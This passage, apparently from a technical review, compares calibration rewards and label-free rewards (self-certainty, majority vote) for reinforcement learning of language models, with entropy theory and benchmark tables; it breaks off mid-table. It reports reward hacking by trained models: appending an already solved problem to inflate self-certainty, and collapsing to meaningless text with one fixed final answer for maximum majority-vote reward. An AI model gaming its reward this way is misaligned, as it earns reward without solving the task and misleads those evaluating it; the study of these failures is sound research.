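The average target in this example is 0.25, which matches the true success rate, but the median minimises absolute error. A model that could not tell its correct rollouts from its wrong ones would therefore do best to state the median, 0.125. Tan and colleagues also note that the reward does not meet the requirement that honest confidence be optimal.

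In Ma and colleagues' tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five mathematics benchmarks. Without separate optimization, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence for separating the rewards than Proposition 4.2.

### Whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy

Experiments with the same methods disagree about their effect on accuracy. The averages for Qwen3-14B and Llama below are simple means of the five benchmark scores:

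| Study, model and test | Correctness reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
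| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy by about 4 points in all three models. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% with RLCR, 40.0% with GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence, and 41.6% with DCPO. The difference between RLCR and GRPO is about two questions out of 30.

The prompt accounts for part of the average difference in Qwen3-8B. When the GRPO model also had to state a confidence, it lost 3 points and was only 0.9 points ahead of RLCR. The prompt does not explain DCPO's advantage over RLCR, because both methods trained the model to state its confidence.

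Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, the same collection of mathematics problems, and found that RLCR did not reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared the RLCR reward with a correctness reward on ten groups of questions, sorted by dataset and difficulty. Accuracy was lower with RLCR in nine groups, but by at most 2.1 points.

Calibration therefore does not require a loss of about 4 points. Small losses are plausible, especially on hard problems, because RLCR's expected reward is p², where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 10% to 20% increases this reward by only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by 0.17. A correctness reward would increase by 0.10 in both cases. Before any standardization, RLCR therefore rewards progress less on hard problems than on easy ones.

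### Calibrating agreement

Yu and colleagues calibrate agreement between rollouts instead of stated confidence. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), adds a second reward to the one for correctness. For a correct rollout, this reward is the share of other rollouts that agree with it, and for a wrong one, it is the share that disagree. This encourages the model to repeat correct answers and vary its wrong ones, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness.

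The second reward would be harmful by itself. In the example of eight rollouts with a correct answer of 12, it gives these values:

| Answer | Number of rollouts | Calibration reward | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 9 or 7 | 1 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The calibration reward is highest for wrong answers that occur only once. CSR therefore starts with a small weight on this reward and raises it during training, eventually above the weight on correctness. In this example, a weight above 1.17 would give the answers 9 and 7 more reward than the correct one. The method relies on correct rollouts becoming common before the weight gets that high.

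CSR improved calibration in all three models, but reduced accuracy on HotpotQA compared with label-based training:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy, label-based → CSR | HotpotQA ECE, label-based → CSR | Average ECE on four sets, label-based → CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.8% → 27.0% | 0.257 → 0.098 | 0.186 → 0.108 |
| Qwen | 25.5% → 24.4% | 0.301 → 0.115 | 0.258 → 0.111 |
| Mistral | 30.7% → 29.8% | 0.253 → 0.097 | 0.206 → 0.130 |

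AUROC on HotpotQA also rose, by 0.08 to 0.10, so the improvement is more than a general reduction in confidence.

### Why stated confidence stays bunched at high values

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that calibration rewards often leave stated confidence clustered at a few high values. They sampled ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers was also clustered at high values.

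RLCR lowered ECE in Qwen3-8B, but the model still used few distinct confidence values per question. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on Minerva Math than on MATH500, while its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. AUROC did not improve during training, although on the final mathematics benchmarks it was 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the starting model. RLCR may therefore teach the model to separate correct from incorrect answers somewhat better, while leaving it overconfident on hard questions.

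Wang and colleagues attribute the bunching to the same property of policy gradients that slows the growth of rare tokens. The push on the logit of a confidence value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where π_i is the probability of stating value i, u_i is its expected calibration reward, and J is the average over all values. Suppose that an answer is correct 40% of the time, and the model states 0.95 with a probability of 99% and 0.40 with a probability of 1%. The value 0.40 has a much better expected reward, but the push on its logit is only 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. Small rollout groups make this worse, because most groups contain no example of the rare value.

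Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to broaden the model's range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses per question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They balance the examples so every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all responses, but reasoning only from correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics questions and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions, and accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both.

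Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that stated confidence bunched at a few values after training with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. They measured the effective number of confidence values as 1/Σp², where p is the share of responses that state each value. If 80% of responses state 0.95 and 20% state 0.90, the effective number is about 1.5. The measured number was below ten for all three methods, which conflicts with Ma and colleagues' description of DCPO's confidence distribution as balanced and continuous.

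Fan and colleagues blame sampling confidence as text. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens for high and low confidence and uses their relative probability as the confidence score. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, and ordinary gradient descent can train it directly against the correctness labels. In their tests, CREDO gave the best accuracy and calibration in both mathematics and programming. CalibSFT reduced the bunching even though the model still wrote its confidence as a number, which suggests that sampling confidence as text is not the only problem.

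## Theory: what changes when certainty replaces correctness

Replacing answer labels with the model's own certainty as the reward changes which responses training reinforces, but not the update rule. The covariance theorem therefore still applies, and entropy falls whenever likely responses have higher advantages than unlikely ones. With labels, this depends on how often the policy's most likely answer is correct, whereas most certainty rewards give that answer the higher advantage even when it is wrong.

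### The two-token example without labels

In the two-token example, the policy chooses between tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the common token is correct, GRPO's standardized advantages are 0.5 for the common token and −2 for the rare one. If the rare token is correct, they are −0.5 and 2.

If the reward is instead the log-probability of the chosen token, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, with a mean of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so the advantages are 0.5 and −2 whichever token is correct. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote gives the same advantages as long as the common token gets the most votes. In a group of eight rollouts, the rare token gets the most votes only 1% of the time and ties another 5%.

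Under natural policy gradient, entropy then always falls by about 0.55η. With labels, the average fall is 0.55η(2q − 1), where q is the share of choices in which the common token is correct:

| q | Change in entropy with labels | Change with a log-probability or majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.55η | −0.55η |
| 0.9 | −0.44η | −0.55η |
| 0.75 | −0.28η | −0.55η |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.55η |
| 0.3 | +0.22η | −0.55η |

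At q = 0.75, entropy falls half as fast with labels as with a certainty reward. The updates are identical when the common token is right. When it is wrong, labels raise entropy by 0.55η and a certainty reward lowers it by the same amount.

The example is a special case of a more general formula. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and standardized advantages have a standard deviation of 1. The covariance theorem therefore becomes

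$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where ρ is the correlation between log-probability and reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the log-probability. A log-probability reward has a correlation of 1, so no other standardized reward can lower entropy faster under this rule.

In the eight-rollout example, the answers 15, 12, 9 and 7 have shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. If each answer counts as a single action, a log-probability reward lowers entropy by 0.57η and a majority-vote reward lowers it by 0.52η. A reward based on labels raises it by 0.10η, because the correct answer, 12, is less common than the wrong answer, 15.

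The two-token example also gives a prediction about overconfidence. At q = 0.75, the policy starts with 80% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 5 points. A certainty reward eventually raises its confidence to 100%, and the same answers are still right 75% of the time, so overconfidence grows to 25 points. The effect of labels depends on whether the model can tell the problems apart:

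- If it can, labels lead it to the correct answer on each problem, and overconfidence falls to zero. The excess overconfidence from the certainty reward is then 25 points.
- If it cannot, labels also push it towards 100% confidence in the common answer, only more slowly. Both rewards end at the same overconfidence, and the excess is zero.

Labels therefore reduce overconfidence only where the model can learn to recognize its mistakes. This fits the calibration results, in which training with labels reduced overconfidence on questions similar to the training questions but increased it on others.

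### When the pressure stops

Rewards based on labels produce no update when a group's rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and rewards based on a majority vote produce none when the rollouts all give the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) leaves such prompts out of its analysis because they carry little learning signal.

A self-certainty score is continuous, and two different responses almost never have exactly the same score. The three rewards therefore stop producing updates under different conditions:

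| Eight rollouts for one prompt | Labels | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some correct, some wrong | Update | Update | Update |
| All correct | No update | No update | Update |
| All wrong, with the same answer | No update | No update | Update |
| All wrong, with different answers | No update | Update | Update |

Suppose eight rollouts on a hard problem are all wrong, and only two of them give the same answer. Rewards from ground-truth labels produce no update, because every rollout gets the same reward. Majority-vote rewards give the two matching rollouts an advantage of +1.73 each and the others −0.58 each, so training reinforces a wrong answer only because two rollouts happened to agree.

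Standardization removes differences in scale, so a continuous score does not push the policy any less when the rollouts' scores are nearly equal. If all eight rollouts correctly end in 12 and their scores differ by a thousandth, their advantages are as large on average as those in a group split between right and wrong answers. Software that adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero weakens the update only once the differences are about as small as that constant.

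This matters most late in training. When a policy answers a problem correctly 99% of the time, self-certainty still produces an update for nearly every group of eight, about 13 times as often as labels do. Most of these updates shift probability between different ways of writing the same answer, so they can keep narrowing the wording after there is nothing left to learn about the answer. Only something other than the reward, such as a reference-model penalty or a falling learning rate, can then stop the narrowing.

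### A convergence theorem for majority voting

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* includes a proposition that majority-vote training drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add a rate of convergence and describe the final policy. Their argument has four steps:

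1. At step k, the training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy π_k. The best policy for this objective is proportional to π_k(y)e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward for response y.
2. The majority-vote reward is 1 or 0. Every response with the majority answer therefore gains a factor of e^(1/β) over all other responses.
3. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, the best policy raises it to

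$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

4. A real update covers only a fraction f of the distance from p to p*. As long as f does not shrink towards zero, repeated updates bring p to 1.

With β = 1 and full updates (f = 1), the example of eight rollouts develops as follows. The last column applies the same rule with labels:

| Updates | Majority vote: wrong answer 15 | Majority vote: correct answer 12 | Labels: correct answer 12 |
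|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 13.4% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.0% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.4% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3% | 98.0% |

Confidence approaches 100% under both rewards, but under the majority vote accuracy approaches zero.

The theorem explicitly assumes that the majority answer never changes during training, which is more plausible for large groups of rollouts than for small ones, and that every update increases the majority's share. In the main text, He and colleagues require only that the share increase by some amount, which is not enough. A share that rose from 50% to 60%, 65% and 67.5%, with each gain half the previous one, would increase forever without passing 70%. The proof in their appendix uses the stronger condition that f stays above some fixed minimum.

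The convergence rate also needs a qualification. The theorem gives it as e^(−1/β), the factor by which the remaining probability of all other answers shrinks at each step. This holds only near the end of training and only for full updates. For partial updates, the factor is

$$1 - f\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

With β = 0.04, the penalty weight in *DeepSeekMath*, e^(−1/β) is practically zero, so the factor is 1 − f. The speed then depends on how far each update goes and hardly at all on β.

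The penalty is measured from the current policy, so it limits the size of each step but does not keep the model near its starting point. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the example above at 73.1%. With a weight of 0.04, though, that penalty would still allow the majority's share to rise above 99.99%, at least for an unstandardized reward of 1.

The final policy, which He et al. call deterministic, is deterministic only in its answer. Under their formula, responses with the majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another. If two derivations of 15 start out equally likely, they remain so. In theory, majority voting can therefore remove all variation in the answer while leaving considerable token entropy.

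### How well the theorem fits real training

He and colleagues tested the assumptions by training separately on each of four problems chosen at random from MATH500, with 1,024 rollouts per step for 50 steps. The most common answer never changed during training on any of the problems. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%.

Between steps 20 and 50, the share of all other answers shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step, roughly as the theorem predicts. The earlier steps were less regular. Between steps 15 and 20, the majority's share jumped from 26–51% to 80–91%. This jump would not occur if every step shrank the other answers' share by the same fraction, but the theorem allows the fraction to vary.

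Another test, with many prompts, supports the theorem less well. He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and made 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 dropped to zero. They take this to confirm that training can reach the predicted optimum.

With one prompt per update, however, each prompt contributed only one update, so the theorem, which describes repeated updates on the same prompt, cannot explain a perfect reward. The model must have learned something that carried over between prompts through its shared parameters.

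The theorem treats each prompt separately and also predicts a milder result. On the training prompts, accuracy should end at the share of prompts whose initial majority answer was correct. For most models this is higher than the accuracy of single responses, so training should help on average. Accuracy can collapse on problems the model used to solve only if the majority answers change, and the theorem assumes they do not. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes one way they could change. If a model learns to answer "0" to every maths problem, "0" becomes the majority answer every time.

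The theorem therefore explains why training strengthens wrong majority answers, but not the full collapse that researchers have observed in longer runs.

### Extending the result to other rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to any reward that is higher for more likely responses. Each update then widens the gap between a likely response and an unlikely one, so the likely response stays more likely in the next round. They describe this extension as a proof sketch.

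For a reward equal to the average log-probability per token, and responses of equal length |y|, the best policy at each step is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\,1 + 1/(\beta |y|)}$$

With β = 0.005 and 200 tokens, the exponent is 2, so a full update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a policy gives the correct answer in two wordings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more common wording rises to 69%, 84% and 96% after one, two and three full updates. Under a majority vote, the split would stay at 60% to 40%. Log-probability rewards thus remove variation in wording that majority voting preserves, which should raise token-based confidence further.

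The argument fails when responses differ in length. A response of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 35% and an average log-probability of −0.105. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.6% but an average log-probability of −0.051, so it gets the higher reward even though it is much less likely.

Proposition 3 of *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. The paper states that this reward lowers policy entropy under natural policy gradient because the reward is strongly correlated with the log-probability of the response. The correlation is perfect and the proposition holds when responses have equal length, but the correlation can be negative when their lengths differ, as it is for the two responses above.

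Length effects also appeared in training. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the total log-probability of a response, its responses quickly became shorter. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for the average per token, its responses became too long. Performance got worse in both cases.

He et al. leave self-certainty out of the extension because a very unlikely response can be as far from a uniform distribution as a likely one, so a higher probability does not guarantee a higher score. They still expect self-certainty to favour peaked distributions, and they state in their abstract that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution. For self-certainty, that claim rests on an informal argument and experiments.

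### Why high self-certainty does not require low entropy

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens that the policy almost never chooses contribute little. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, and a token contributes more the less likely it is. The two measures can therefore rank distributions differently, as these examples with four tokens show:

| Token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
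|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.267 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.273 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.075 |
| Three at almost 1/3, one at 0.000000001 | 1.10 | 4.618 |

The policy in the second row splits most of its probability about evenly between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is slightly higher than that of the policy in the first row, which puts most of its probability on one. The last policy splits nearly all of its probability about evenly among three tokens and has by far the highest self-certainty, only because the fourth token's probability is close to zero. As that probability approaches zero, self-certainty grows without limit while entropy stays near 1.10 nats.

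Unlikely tokens affect self-certainty even more in a vocabulary of realistic size. Suppose there are 150,000 tokens and two of them share nearly all the probability equally. If the policy moves from this even split to 99% and 1%, entropy falls from about 0.69 to 0.06 nats, but self-certainty rises by only 0.00002. If the policy instead keeps the even split and every other token becomes 1% less likely than before, self-certainty rises by 0.01, about 470 times as much.

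In practice, high self-certainty and low entropy often occur together. When a model assigns a high probability to one token, that token's logit is usually far above the rest, which lowers the probability of all the others. Rewarding self-certainty should therefore usually lower entropy, but this depends on the probabilities the model assigns to unlikely tokens and does not follow from the definition of self-certainty.

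### The proof for self-certainty and the update that Intuitor makes

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that a self-certainty reward does lower entropy. Their Proposition 2 considers a policy with a free logit for each token and calculates the slope of self-certainty with respect to each logit. In a vocabulary of V tokens, a training step changes the logit of token j by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\left(\pi_j - \frac{1}{V}\right)$$

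This raises the logits of tokens that are more likely than average and lowers the others. By the covariance theorem, the change in entropy is −η times the covariance between ln π and π. Since ln π increases with π, the covariance is never negative, and entropy falls unless all tokens are equally likely.

The calculation is correct, but it describes a different training method from Intuitor. The expected reward depends on the model's parameters in two ways, because the parameters determine both the score of each response and how often the policy produces it. Its gradient therefore has two terms:

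$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla r(y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\bigr]$$

The ∇r term changes the distributions so that the same responses score higher, while the ∇ln π term makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Proposition 2 uses only the ∇r term. Intuitor uses only the ∇ln π term because it treats the standardized scores as fixed advantages.

The difference is clearest for single-token responses, the case in the proof. Self-certainty is computed from the whole next-token distribution, so it is the same whichever token the policy samples. All rollouts for the prompt therefore get the same score, every advantage is zero, and Intuitor makes no update, whereas Proposition 2 predicts that entropy falls here.

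The same caution applies to Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues, which concerns a reward for low token entropy. They observe that the average of this reward is exactly minus the policy entropy, so maximizing it means minimizing entropy. This is true of the objective, but an update that treats the scores as fixed follows only part of the objective's gradient.

In longer responses, Intuitor can still change entropy, because an early token affects which distributions come later. Suppose the policy starts with token X with probability 0.8 or token Y with probability 0.2. After X, the next nine positions all have the distribution 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03. After Y, they all have 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01. Responses that start with Y have slightly higher self-certainty, and standardization turns the small difference into advantages of +2 for Y and −0.5 for X. As Y becomes more common, average entropy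 over the ten positions rises from 0.48 to 0.71 nats, even though self-certainty also increases.

If the two later distributions were swapped, the policy would move towards X, and average entropy would fall. This case is probably more common, since the measures often agree. In that case, Intuitor lowers entropy mainly by making the policy more likely to generate passages where it is already certain. Clipping can lower entropy further regardless of the reward, as the coin-toss experiments showed. Entropy fell steadily when Zhang and colleagues trained with self-certainty, but Proposition 2 does not establish why.

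Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of update. When they used self-certainty directly as the training loss, it rose rapidly, and accuracy improved at first but then collapsed. Intuitor's policy-gradient version trained stably. They attribute the difference to Intuitor using self-certainty only as a relative weight between responses, which gives the model less opportunity to inflate its score without solving problems better. Proposition 2 therefore describes the version that collapsed more closely than it describes Intuitor.

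## Side-by-side training runs with and without labels

In theory, a certainty reward lowers entropy faster than a label-based reward does and reinforces a favoured answer even when it is wrong. Several research groups have tested the consequences by training the same model with different rewards. Models trained without labels usually improve about as much at first as those trained with them. Their accuracy then stalls or falls, at a point that depends on the reward, the model and the training settings.

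### Intuitor compared with labels

The most favourable results come from Zhao and colleagues, who compared Intuitor's self-certainty reward with label-based GRPO and with a majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, for 58 steps, or one pass through the data. Each step used 128 problems, with seven rollouts per problem. The label-based and self-certainty runs used the same settings. In CRUXEval-O, one of the tests, the model predicts the output of short programs.

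| Test | Before training | Labels | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.9% |

On MATH500, the model trained with self-certainty got 12 fewer questions right out of 500 than the model trained with labels, a gap that could easily be chance. On GSM8K, the gap was about 45 questions out of 1,319, which is harder to attribute to chance.

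The self-certainty model did much better at programming than the label-trained one, although neither had trained on programming problems. It tended to reason in words before writing code, while the label-trained model usually wrote code directly and sometimes returned the empty template or refused to answer. Part of the difference therefore comes from how well the models followed instructions.

The programming advantage also depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the self-certainty model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. Without the penalty it scored 8.1%, which is below the starting model. In larger models and other families, the advantage mostly disappeared:

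| Model | MATH, labels | MATH, self-certainty | LiveCodeBench, labels | LiveCodeBench, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 53.0% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 61.2% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.8% | 77.0% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.4% | 47.6% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 37.4% | 37.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

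In mathematics, training on self-certainty gave scores within 3 points of training on labels for all six models. This is good evidence that short runs can do without labels, at least on problems like these. With the original recipe, however, training of the larger models broke down at the very start, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts.

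### A frozen scorer

Intuitor scores rollouts with the current policy, so the scorer changes during training. To test whether this matters, Zhao and colleagues also trained a policy against a scorer frozen at the starting model. Around step 100, this policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so confident extra text raises the score without improving the original answer.

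Updating the scorer prevented this exploit in one run, and training remained stable. But this does not guarantee stability, since accuracy still declined in other experiments that computed self-certainty from the current policy.

### A decline with the same model and reward

Zhang and colleagues, who offered the proof that self-certainty rewards lower entropy, also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with self-certainty. They used 128 problems per step, as in the Intuitor experiment, and eight rollouts per problem. Accuracy peaked at step 20 among the checkpoints they report:

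| Step | GSM8K | MATH500 | Right answers on MATH500, in any format | Right answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 52.4% | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 77.8% | 58.3% | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 75.6% | 52.6% | 261 | 261 |
| 60 | 70.1% | 49.6% | | |
| 80 | 67.0% | 45.4% | | |

The counts cover 495 or 496 responses. At step 40, the categories add up to 261 right answers, which matches the reported accuracy of 52.6%. The paper gives 235 because it swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.

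The MATH500 accuracy score counts only answers in the required format. Over the first 20 steps it rose by 6 points while the number of right answers fell by two, so the whole gain came from formatting. By step 40, formatting errors had almost disappeared, so the later fall in accuracy came from a loss of right answers.

Some formatting errors occurred because responses hit the length limit. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, kept checking it by other methods, and hit the limit before stating it in the required form. Training shortened responses, which helped.

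Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to a decline in transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency of these words fell by more than half within 40 steps. With fewer of them, the model finishes sooner, which helps at first. They argue that it later stops questioning its first idea and becomes overconfident.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In Qwen3-4B, transitional words were as common at step 80 as at step 20, yet accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 57.1% to 52.2%. Testing the explanation would require changing the frequency of these words directly.

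The results also varied with the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, improved from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.6% to 49.6%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 nats or more improved considerably, while those at 0.44 or below gained little or nothing. They conclude that label-free rewards help models with high initial entropy. But blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the high-entropy blends may have improved more only because they had more formatting errors to correct.

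### Why the two experiments disagree

The self-certainty model scored 61.2% on MATH500 in one experiment and 49.6% in the other after almost the same number of steps, so step count cannot explain the difference. Formatting cannot explain most of it either, because few formatting errors remained in the declining run.

The learning rate is a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues list 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 3B model in their table of settings, although their main text implies a value ten times as high. Zhang and colleagues do not state theirs. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Intuitor, accuracy rose briefly and then declined at 3 × 10⁻⁶, but training stayed stable at 1 × 10⁻⁶, so a threefold increase in the learning rate can be enough to make a run decline.

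Intuitor's learning rate also followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it towards zero by the end of the run. The last steps therefore change the model very little, much as if training had stopped early. Two smaller differences may have contributed. Intuitor's table of settings lists a reference-model penalty of 0.0005, although the main text gives 0.005, the value used in the declining run. Its prompt for the 3B model also included an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer, which the other prompt lacked.

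The experiments agree better on when the gains occur. Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy after ten steps:

| Step | GSM8K, labels | GSM8K, self-certainty | MATH500, labels | MATH500, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 75.8% | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| 58 | 82.6% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.2% |

The model trained with self-certainty was ahead at step 10 but did not improve further, while the model trained with labels continued to improve. Zhao and colleagues attribute the early lead to a reward that reflects every token. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that training with self-certainty quickly corrects the form of the responses, after which the model can learn little more from it.

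### Majority vote over longer runs

He et al., who proved the sharpening theorem for majority voting, compared training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority-vote rewards with training it on rewards based on labels. They used about 17,000 problems, eight rollouts per problem and one update per batch, with no reference-model penalty or entropy bonus. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 responses per question.

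Early in training, the run rewarded by majority vote matched or exceeded the run with labels on all three tests. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its entropy also dropped faster than with labels, as the covariance theorem predicts. Clipping should have almost no effect with one update per batch, so the difference in entropy probably comes from the reward.

He and colleagues tracked the decline using reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from labels. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the vote wrongly rewards the four that end in 15 and withholds the reward from the two that correctly end in 12. Only the other two receive the right reward, so reward accuracy is 25%. If all eight ended in 15, reward accuracy would be zero, even though the majority-vote reward would be at its maximum.

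Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem, and trained on three sets of problems:

| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Result compared with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past AIME questions | 919 | 57 | About the same peak accuracy |
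| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | About the same peak accuracy, but collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Similar at first, then a peak at 400 to 600 steps and a decline |

With each training set, the majority-vote run roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy at its peak. On DAPO, that peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with labels, which kept improving after the majority-vote run began to decline. The peak came about halfway through the first pass, before the policy had seen any problem twice, so repetition of the training problems cannot have caused the decline.

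After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes a similar shortcut, in which a model answers "0" to everything. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can get the maximum reward even when the rest of its text is meaningless.

The random text had very high entropy, so a policy's average token entropy can rise while it becomes certain of its answer. This makes low entropy an unreliable warning sign of this collapse. A sudden jump in divergence from the starting model was a better sign, and coincided with the fall in accuracy.

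### How far tuning can delay the collapse

He and colleagues varied the settings of the majority-vote runs one at a time. One pass through their training data takes about 270 steps.

| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 64 updates per batch instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 rollouts per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer rollouts per problem | No collapse within one pass |
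| Reference-model penalty with a weight of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |
| Most stable settings combined | Collapse after about 1,000 steps |

More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also made the collapse happen earlier. He et al. attribute this to a stronger push towards the majority answer. Another possible reason is that larger groups are less often unanimous, so more of them produce an update.

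Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak. He et al. conclude that tuning can only delay the collapse. Their evidence is strong for one small model trained on many problems, but some runs on small problem sets in the same study did not collapse.

### Five label-free rewards

He and colleagues then compared five label-free rewards on the same model, after tuning the settings for each one separately:

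| Reward | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Low average token entropy | Repetition |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition |

Response length explains the last three failures. Shorter answers get a higher reward when the reward is the probability of the whole response. With the two averages, a model can raise its reward by adding predictable text, and repeated text is very predictable.

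Self-certainty was the reward least sensitive to the number of rollouts and updates per batch, and the only one for which a reference-model penalty prevented collapse. But its accuracy gains were small, and a reward that changes the model little can do less damage. Stability alone therefore doesn't make self-certainty a better training signal.

When He and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.2, entropy stayed high throughout the self-certainty run, and accuracy was lower than at 1.0. This supports the theoretical claim that rewarding self-certainty does not always reduce entropy.

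The ranking of the rewards varies by model. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B runs rewarding self-certainty and low token entropy reached similar peaks, but only the entropy run then declined steadily. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, produced the same character for every prompt when trained with the entropy reward.

The results of Zhang and colleagues on MATH500 include cases in both directions:

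| Model | Step | Self-certainty | Average log-probability | Low token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 52.6% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
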